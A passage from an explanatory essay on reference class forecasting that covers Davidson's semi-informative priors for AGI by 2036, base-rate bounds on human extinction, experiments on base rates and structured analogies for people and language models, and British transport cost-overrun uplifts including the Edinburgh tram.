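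The *start date* determines which failures count. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. Starting then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

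The last input is the *definition of a trial*, initially a calendar year. To stop the length of a trial from affecting the answer, a forecaster can fix the chance of success over a longer period, such as the first 20 years, and calculate f from that, so that shorter trials get a smaller f.

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose f.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Annual first-trial probability |
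|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years. A cautious reading gives AGI a 25% chance in 100 years of effort, and an optimistic one gives it 50% in 50 years | 1/300 to 1/50, and at least 1/3000 |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | There were about ten, and fewer than 0.5 of them should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
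| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history, and they are likelier in years of fast progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 open conjectures each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but its eleven members are all successes, so it has the same flaw as a class selected by outcome. He tries to correct for this with a cautious figure of 1/300. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and picks 1/300 if he has to name one number.

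With one virtual success, the chance of no success in m more trials after n failures is

(1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1).

For f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, the probability of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%. At the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left, so the formula gives 369/379 and the chance falls to 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
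|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

For f = 1/300, nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. The six extra failures only lower the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370. More generally, the failure to build AGI so far is a poor reason to think it very unlikely soon. An f of 1/300 already implies a 50% chance, as of 1956, that AGI would take more than 299 years. Anyone whose estimate for 2036 is around 1% must have started out even more pessimistic.

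### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He sets f so that a field growing at an ordinary 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same answer as before. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about 2.5 ordinary years' worth of trials. That makes roughly 159 past failed trials and 40 more trials by 2036. The formula then gives a 458/498 chance of no AGI by 2036, which raises the chance of AGI by that date from 4% to 8%.

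He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. This requires converting research into an equivalent amount of computation. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. So he counts one doubling of research as about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

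Other versions use biology to set f. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. Another uses the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolution, and starts counting so late that the decades of failure hardly affect the estimate. Averaging the versions gives 15%. The method is no longer purely an outside view, because it depends on extrapolated spending and on a theory about what drives AI progress.

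Davidson combines the definitions of a trial by giving each an initial weight of 30%, with 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. This yields an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 estimate ranges from 1% with cautious inputs to 18% with aggressive ones. He also calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the 2036 estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

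Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible gives another argument against a high f. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. By 2020 they would have been 94% sure that it was impossible, because under Laplace's rule 64 failures in a row would be very unlikely if AGI were possible. With f = 1/300, they would have been only 23% sure.

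### Objections to the method

Taken at face value, the calendar-year model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any year since. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the method. One called the model useless, arguing that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but by the later nineteenth century there were dozens of working designs. The commenter's view was that the chance of success is close to zero until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, and then rises steeply, so it makes little sense to pick out a "first trial", let alone to base later forecasts on its chance of success.

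Another reader replied that invention is often a matter of luck. Thomas Edison went through thousands of plant materials in search of a filament, and he would have succeeded sooner if he had tried carbonised cotton earlier. The critic answered that Edison's search was a short stretch at the end of a much longer effort. A constant chance of success may be reasonable for that stretch but not for the whole history.

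Davidson anticipated the objection and tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because these models put less of the 25% in the early decades and more in the later ones. The critic is right that the simple model describes invention poorly, but correcting it raises the 2036 estimate by less than a factor of two.

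That reassurance holds only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If three independent ones are missing, and each has the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%.

The inputs are also subjective, as Davidson admits. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) stresses how much the conclusion depends on the choice of reference classes. (It also mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) A sceptic might worry that the method would give decent odds to the philosopher's stone too. Davidson replies that alchemy would get a much earlier start date, a lower f and a higher chance of being impossible. These adjustments are sensible, but each is another judgement call. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people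 in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether such judgements tend to be right, but he did not run the test.

The method's most serious limitation is that it leaves out what AI systems can do. It counts the years since 2020 as six failures, and would count them the same way if AI had made no progress in that time. Davidson excluded this evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought the state of AI was a reason to lower the odds for the next few years, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

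Forecasters now mostly adjust in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. These forecasts use different definitions, but all of them imply much faster progress than a prior that gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100.

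To move from a 2.6% chance by 2036 to a 50% chance, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. Someone who starts from a higher figure based on computing power needs weaker evidence, but can't count the growth in computing power again. Recent progress in AI may well be strong enough evidence, but judging whether it is requires an inside view of what the systems can do and what they still lack.

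### Zero extinctions in 200,000 years

A much longer record without the event gives a much tighter bound. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

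These figures come from the same reasoning as the rule of three. At an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% per century, a species has a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 a year it has less than a one-in-a-million chance. The survival of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. This method doesn't require a list of hazards, so the bound covers unknown natural dangers as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

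The obvious objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Any species that examines its own past will find that it has never gone extinct, however dangerous its planet is. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* calls this an *observation selection effect*, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to measure the resulting bias. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening at some point in the past, and humans had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories in which humans survive, the share that includes the catastrophe is

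PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, survivors have a 9% chance of finding such a catastrophe in their past, so if they judged the danger from that past, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q is zero, they will never find one, whatever P is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect their bounds, which are consistent with mammal extinction rates and the typical lifespans of hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives). This comparison is a good check because we can observe the extinction of another species without going extinct ourselves. It works less well for a disaster that would have killed everything on Earth, since no surviving species could have one in its past. For cosmic catastrophes of that kind, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a separate bound designed to avoid the bias.

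People also disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety. Suppose there are 50 safe planets, where humans always survive, and 50 dangerous ones, where they survive on one planet in ten. Humans survive on 55 planets, 50 of which are safe. If you are equally likely to be on any of those 55, you should be 91% confident that your planet is safe, and your survival is good evidence. But suppose a coin toss first decides whether you live on a safe or a dangerous planet, and you are then placed on a planet of that type where humans survived. The chance that your planet is safe is then 50%, and your survival is not evidence of safety. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that selection effects tend to arise from two-stage selection like this, and that anyone who invokes or dismisses them should state their assumptions. The comparison with other mammals is more convincing partly because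 it does not depend on how this question is resolved.

Even if the bound is right, it applies only to dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years. *Extinction of the human species* points out that science and technology have produced nuclear weapons within the last century and will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. The record for a technological danger starts when the technology appears. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the annual risk, which is too high to be reassuring. The record for advanced AI is even shorter, so anyone who wants a base rate has to take one from earlier inventions and defend that choice of reference class.

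## Experiments on whether base rates and analogies improve forecasts

Psychologists have tested thousands of volunteers to see whether taking a base rate from similar cases makes their forecasts more accurate, and researchers have recently run such tests on language models. Most of the results on people favour base rates, but the gains are modest, and few of the experiments separate the use of base rates from the other things careful forecasters do.

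### Teaching people to use base rates

The largest experiment took place inside a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It recruited thousands of volunteers and gave some of them, chosen at random, a short course in forecasting. The volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date.

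Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the early version of the course, which took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for a reference class (the project called it a "comparison class"), to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. In the first year it improved Brier scores by 10%. In the next three years it improved them by 12%, 6% and 7%, each measured on between 200 and 400 people. Among forecasters who worked alone in the first year, the course lowered the average Brier score in a question's opening week from 0.44 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2.

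Because people were assigned to the course at random, it very probably caused the improvement, but it is much less clear that the lesson on base rates did. In the first year, another random group took a different course, which taught them to imagine several futures, question their assumptions and identify causes, but had no lesson on comparison classes. The project's four-year analysis, which counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, found that this course improved scores by 11%, about as much as the one that taught base rates. Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone and found that the course with base rates did better, though both beat no training. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from spending an hour thinking sensibly about how to forecast, with or without a lesson on base rates.

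In the fourth year, the project tried to find out which lessons mattered. The course now taught ten principles, and trained forecasters could tick the ones they had used when they explained a forecast. Across 6,714 explanations, the use of comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores when all ten were analysed together. But the forecasters chose which principles to use, so the more able or diligent ones may have been more likely to look up past cases. Such correlations can mislead. Post-mortems, in which people examine their earlier mistakes, were associated with worse scores, probably because people write them after bad forecasts.

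### Looking for base rates in written explanations

Ticked boxes are also a poor record of how people reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues therefore looked for comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. They trained a computer model on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The model scores any explanation from 0 to 1, based on words such as "average", "year" and "last". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human readers' ratings.

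They applied it first to 485 people recruited for a 2019 tournament through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Forecasters whose explanations scored higher were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records, so comparison-class scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the fourth year, the only one with ticked boxes, the computer's scores predicted accuracy better than the boxes did (0.33 against 0.15), and the two measures agreed poorly.

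These results don't prove that comparison classes made anyone more accurate. People who wrote longer explanations were also more accurate, and in the 2019 data explanation length correlated at more than 0.7 with the comparison-class score. Length and score may both reflect effort. The 0.32 figure also comes from a pool that mixes untrained people working alone with superforecasters working in trained teams, and these groups differ in many other ways.

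The computer model also defines a comparison class loosely. One question in the 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer. Karvetski and colleagues cite a forecaster who noted that the last such launch had been in 2017 as an example of the outside view. The forecaster could have used that fact to work out a rate, but didn't.

The project's randomly assigned conditions give a better indication of causation. The table shows how much each condition raised comparison-class scores, adjusted for explanation length, and how much it improved accuracy.

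| Condition | Rise in comparison-class score | Rise in accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the course | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Being judged on how well explanations followed the course | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The largest of the three gains in accuracy is more than four times the smallest, but they should be about the same size if comparison classes were the main reason for the improvement. The comparison is rough because the scores are imprecise and rounded, but it suggests that teams improved accuracy mostly in other ways. It also suggests that people who expect someone to check for base rates may write about them without forecasting much better.

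### Structured analogies

When past cases are too few or too varied to give a base rate, a forecaster has to rely on analogies and can easily pick one that supports a conclusion already reached. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of US regulators who approved an oil refinery in Maine. The regulators treated the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and did not look for others. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and ten years later a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

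The procedure they proposed, *structured analogies*, separates the search for past cases from the forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
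4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar.

For example, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telephone company listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Under the rule, the forecast was that the bid would end the way the bank takeover had.

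In a 2007 journal article, Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, which they disguised so that experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, artists' occupation of a gallery, and one country's threat to bomb another's dam.

| How experts made the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
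| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, with only one past case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, with two or more past cases | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more past cases, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. The researchers also tried four ways of using all the analogies instead of only the closest, including weighting them by similarity. Each was about 40% accurate, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. This is weak evidence against weighting every analogy by similarity, but eight conflicts are too few to settle the question.

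A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't always assign experts to the two methods at random. They also moved 44 forecasts into the "unaided" group from people who had tried and failed to think of analogies. For the takeover and the dam, the unaided group consisted entirely of such people. The study's biggest gain, from 50% to 92%, was for the dam, but it shows only that experts who knew of a similar dispute did better than experts who didn't.

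For the other six conflicts, the published percentages allow a fairer comparison that groups people by the method they were told to use, whether or not they managed to use it. Accuracy is then about 43% with analogies and 32% without, which reduces the advantage from 14 percentage points to 11. General expertise is also unlikely to explain the advantage, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with structured analogies than those with less experience.

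Later tests are less encouraging. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes in an EU country, which subsidised laptops for students and taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used their own judgement. Another twenty used analogies but made the final forecasts themselves instead of using a rule. Analogies reduced the average error by 8.4%. That average covers only five questions, and analogies did worse on two. The whole gain came from a question about how many weeks the laptop scheme would take to reach half the eligible students. Without that question, the average error was 65% for unaided experts and 72% for those using analogies.

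Five other experts in the same study met for dinner, shared their analogies and agreed on joint forecasts. Their average error was less than half that of the unaided group, but they were a single group of highly qualified people, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami found that both analogies and group discussion improved the forecasts of 55 people with some expertise, but all the forecasts concerned one space mission.

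A procedure like this also can't protect a forecast from a slanted description of the case. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the case as an alarm invites people to think of false alarms, while describing it as a scientific finding about a pollutant would produce a different list of analogies. Forecasters who collect analogies for "AI hype" or for "the arrival of a more intelligent species" face the same problem before they rate any of them.

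### Telling language models to use base rates

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times, changing one instruction each time, without earlier answers affecting later ones. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of asking for a base rate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. One prompt only requested a probability, and the other 37 each added or changed something. The 100 questions covered economics, elections, conflicts, weather and other subjects, and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

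| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

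In the main analysis, only the two prompts in the last rows of the table had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of prompts tested, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found significant benefits from the two base-rate prompts at the top of the table, but it treated all the forecasts as independent even though the four models answered the same questions.

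The models' scores averaged about 0.22, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so an improvement of 0.011, if real, is about a third of the models' advantage over that strategy. There are two reasons to doubt that base rates caused it. Telling a model to reason step by step helped just as much, and the benefit disappeared when Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two instructions in a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

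The harm from Bayesian reasoning is more surprising, since it is the textbook way to adjust a base rate. The prompt made the models' forecasts more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. The models probably invented likelihood ratios that were too strong, which would distort the forecasts even if the arithmetic was correct. People who update a base rate for AGI with guessed likelihood ratios can make the same mistake.

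*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 judged scientific hypotheses after seeing evidence. Half of the hypotheses were supported, so the base rate was 50%. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, each model assigned the supported one a higher probability about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%, partly because their probabilities were too far from the base rate. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat better calibrated but made them worse at distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, even though 50% was the correct base rate. People forecasting AI can't count on knowing the correct base rate. Training models to score well improved both their calibration and their ability to distinguish the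 hypotheses.

Combining a base rate with a model's answer afterwards may work better than putting it in the prompt. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), averaging a model's forecasts with statistical forecasts based on past data improved the Brier score to 0.169, from 0.174 for the statistical forecasts alone. Showing the model an outside probability before it answered improved its own score, but halved the benefit of combining its answer with that probability, because the two were now much more alike. Kahneman's advice to start from the base rate and adjust may therefore suit a lone forecaster, but someone who plans to average several opinions should probably collect them before mentioning the base rate.

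Better information seems to improve forecasts more than better instructions do. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tools to search dated news and do calculations, then tested them on 230 events from a prediction market. The tools improved the Brier scores of all 12, though every model still did worse than the market. Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, added no facts, so a model that was asked for a base rate had to recall or invent one.

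### Short deadlines and plentiful precedents

These experiments used questions that resolve quickly, because researchers need the answers to score the forecasts. Questions in the first two years of the IARPA tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Over a few months, "nothing will change" is often a good forecast, and a base rate helps people see that. The project's researchers argued that the outside view had worked even for events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. But a forecaster can get that question right by noticing that dramatic changes seldom happen within a few months. Knowing that is little help in forecasting whether a dramatic change will happen within 30 years.

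Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organisers also avoided very unlikely events, picking questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Skill at telling 30% from 50% may not carry over to telling 0.1% from 1%, and the Brier score is bad at measuring the latter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who says 5% is only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 worse than that of one who says 1%. Showing this difference reliably would take a couple of hundred independent questions, and nobody has that many resolved questions about events like the arrival of AGI.

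Kokotajlo wrote this review before he turned against the term "outside view". He accepted that the tournament did not directly show whether reference classes work for questions about advanced AI, and that political events become much harder to predict five or more years ahead. But people who were accurate on one kind of political question tended to be accurate on others, so he thought the habits behind that accuracy were probably general. He concluded that forecasters should use the outside view far more than comes naturally. Part of his evidence was an earlier tournament of Tetlock's in which simple trend extrapolations beat every group of human experts. Under his later classification, that result supports extrapolating trends rather than using reference classes.

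The experiment on conflicts most resembles forecasting AGI, because its experts had no dataset and relied on a few loosely similar cases. Analogies helped them most when they knew of at least two such cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but nobody has direct experience of a technology that can do all human cognitive work. Experts who could think of only one past case were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who tried and could think of none.

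## What the records of completed projects show

Unlike the experts in the conflict experiment, people who plan roads and railways can look up the forecasts and final costs of hundreds of past projects, so reference class forecasting has been tested much more fully in transport planning.

In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005), Flyvbjerg compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with their budgets at the time of the decision to build. Nine in ten projects went over budget. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest technical mistakes should lead to overestimates about as often as underestimates, and should become rarer as forecasters learn. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism, like that of Kahneman's curriculum team,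 and deliberate underestimates by promoters who want their projects approved.

### Turning past overruns into a budget

After choosing a class and working out the distribution of its overruns, the planner adds an *uplift* to the estimate. If a share q of past projects overran by no more than u, then a budget of

estimate × (1 + u)

should be enough with probability q. Flyvbjerg works this out from 172 roads. A road with an estimated cost of £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, £132 million for an 80% chance and £145 million for a 90% chance. A ministry that pays for hundreds of roads can accept the even chance, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. A town that is building one bridge and has no other money should want more certainty.

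This reference class consists of forecasting errors, so a cheap bypass and an expensive motorway can belong to the same class if planners misjudge their costs by similar percentages.

The British government has required uplifts of this sort for large transport projects since 2004. The table combines overruns from the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) with uplifts from its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024). The overruns are measured from the estimate in the final business case, excluding any allowance for risk.

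| Type of project | Past projects | Average overrun | Median overrun | 80% overran by no more than | Uplift for an early plan | Uplift for a final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% | 46% | 20% |
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% | 55% | 28% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% | 70% | 44% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% | 69% | 42% |

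The average for rail was 45% in Flyvbjerg's 58 projects and is 30% here. Part of the drop may come from leaving the top and bottom 5% of projects out of the newer averages. Even so, a base rate taken from 58 cases can evidently change a lot when more cases are added, and most of the reference classes proposed for AI have far fewer.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a plan for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The official rail uplifts were 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. Arup applied them to the basic cost and got £357 million and £400 million. Arup thought even these figures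 were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for finished plans and this one was at an early stage.

Nobody can score that forecast exactly, because the city later built a different route. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the first budget for a line from the airport to Newhaven was £545 million, with opening planned for 2011. The line opened in May 2014, but only as far as York Place. The Edinburgh Reporter (2023) gives the reported cost as £776.7 million and the public inquiry's best estimate as £835.7 million. The inquiry's figure is higher because the council had charged some costs to other budgets and left out the cost of borrowing. The council then spent another £207.3 million to reach Newhaven in 2023, according to The Herald. Adding that to the inquiry's estimate gives a total of £1,043 million, nearly twice the first budget before adjusting for inflation.

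The inquiry commissioned a separate review of how the project had handled risk. That review, Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), put the overrun at 52% in real terms. This was between the two uplifts that Arup had used and far below the review's 143% threshold for calling a light rail project an outlier, so Edinburgh's result was bad but ordinary for its class. Yet in 2005 the project team had claimed to be more than 95% certain of keeping to its budget, when data available at the time suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. The team's detailed risk analysis put the uplift needed for 90% certainty at 15%, while the official rail uplift for that level of certainty was 68%.

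The inquiry's 957-page final report identifies mismanagement by the promoter as one of many causes. The 2004 rail uplifts had already allowed for problems on about that scale.

### Tests against conventional estimates

One project proves little, and Flyvbjerg helped design the uplifts that it seems to support. The best independent test is *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which covers 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% for the 50 large public projects in an earlier government review.

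This comparison overstates the method's benefit. The 50 earlier projects were of many kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which overrun less than most projects. The later budgets also included the uplifts, so some of the improvement comes from asking for more money at the start. The method is meant to correct budgets, but the figures don't show that anybody built a road more cheaply. Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst.

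Park's other comparison is more informative because it tests whether the stated probabilities were right. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. With only 39 projects, a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in ten if the true chance were 50%, so the British budgets look well calibrated or slightly generous. American planners, who relied on simulations of each project's own risks, aimed for a 70% chance, but 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget. A shortfall that large would happen by luck well under 1% of the time if the true chance were 70%.

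The uplifts did not make individual projects predictable. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over and were more scattered than the American ones. Reference class forecasting seems to have removed most of the average error without reducing the spread.

Other tests mostly favour the method too. The Department for Transport cites a study of 56 projects in which the method beat both simulation and a standard technique for tracking costs during construction. It also cites research on 420 Turkish buildings in which the method was most accurate early on. Many such tests apply the method to projects that are already finished. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a railway signalling programme, argues that the method was inaccurate there. The Department for Transport's review of the research concludes that the method outperforms others only if the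 past projects are similar, numerous and large enough.

De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, checked that review for the ministry and agreed that the method is the best choice for early plans. They asked for a test that calculates the uplifts from some of the projects and checks how well they predict the rest, which nobody had yet done with the new data. They also thought that machine learning could do better once a detailed plan exists, by predicting overruns for each activity. That would still use past cases, but it would look at the parts of a project, much as the inside view does.

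### What critics say about the uplifts

A planner can't use a single uplift for all railways to judge which of two railways is more likely to overrun. The *Transport Appraisal Review*, written by a panel that examined the British ministry's methods in 2026, calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value" unless they distinguish accurately between projects, for instance by geology or the permissions required. The ministry's consultants had found no statistically significant differences between bridges and tunnels, between regions, or between large and small projects. But De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that some samples were too small to reveal a difference, and that the consultants had compared medians even though the distributions had visibly different shapes.

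If planners may argue that their project is safer than average, they can bring back the optimism that the uplift was meant to remove. Flyvbjerg and Budzier would allow such adjustments only on objective evidence. They cite Edinburgh's contracts as a warning, because the planners credited them with reducing risk before anyone had tested them. Better records of geology and permits could satisfy both the panel and the method's defenders. Until someone collects those records, a crude uplift seems safer than a promoter's assurance that a particular railway is less risky.

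A second complaint is that people spend whatever is in the budget. Flyvbjerg accepts that this is a risk and recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs. Under the British guidance, officials also use the uplift only to decide whether a project is worth building, and set its actual reserves from a separate analysis of risks. Planners might still lower their first estimates, knowing that someone will raise them. Actuaries have also complained that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). Park's results can't show how much the uplifts raised spending, because nobody knows what the same roads would have cost with smaller budgets.

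Critics also dispute where to start measuring. The Sydney Opera House's overrun is usually given as 1,400%, but the architect's son told Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, that politicians had published an eighth of the real budget to get the project approved. He said the overrun was only 100% when measured from the real budget. Rail overruns are also measured from a figure that excludes the contingency planners set aside, so an overrun of 20% does not mean they underforecast the cost by 20%, according to a Department for Transport note. For finished road plans, the department's old uplift was 3% and the new average overrun is 22%. De Reyck and colleagues think the gap may arise because planners added the 3% to an estimate that already allowed for known risks.

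Flyvbjerg measures every project from the budget at the decision to build, because people used that figure to decide. This is reasonable, and any consistent starting point will do if planners apply the uplift to the same kind of estimate. Applying it to a different kind can cause an error as large as the bias it is meant to correct.

### The heavy tail of IT projects

In the table, the median IT project came in on budget, yet the average overrun was 42%. A few disasters account for the difference. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 IT projects and found that their overruns follow a *power law*. Above some threshold x₀, the chance that an overrun exceeds x is proportional to

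(x / x₀)^(−α),

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, an overrun above 400% is half as likely as one above 200%. Under the bell curve that managers usually assume, it would be almost impossible by comparison. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail is heavy because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can set off a chain of faults, and they reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation.

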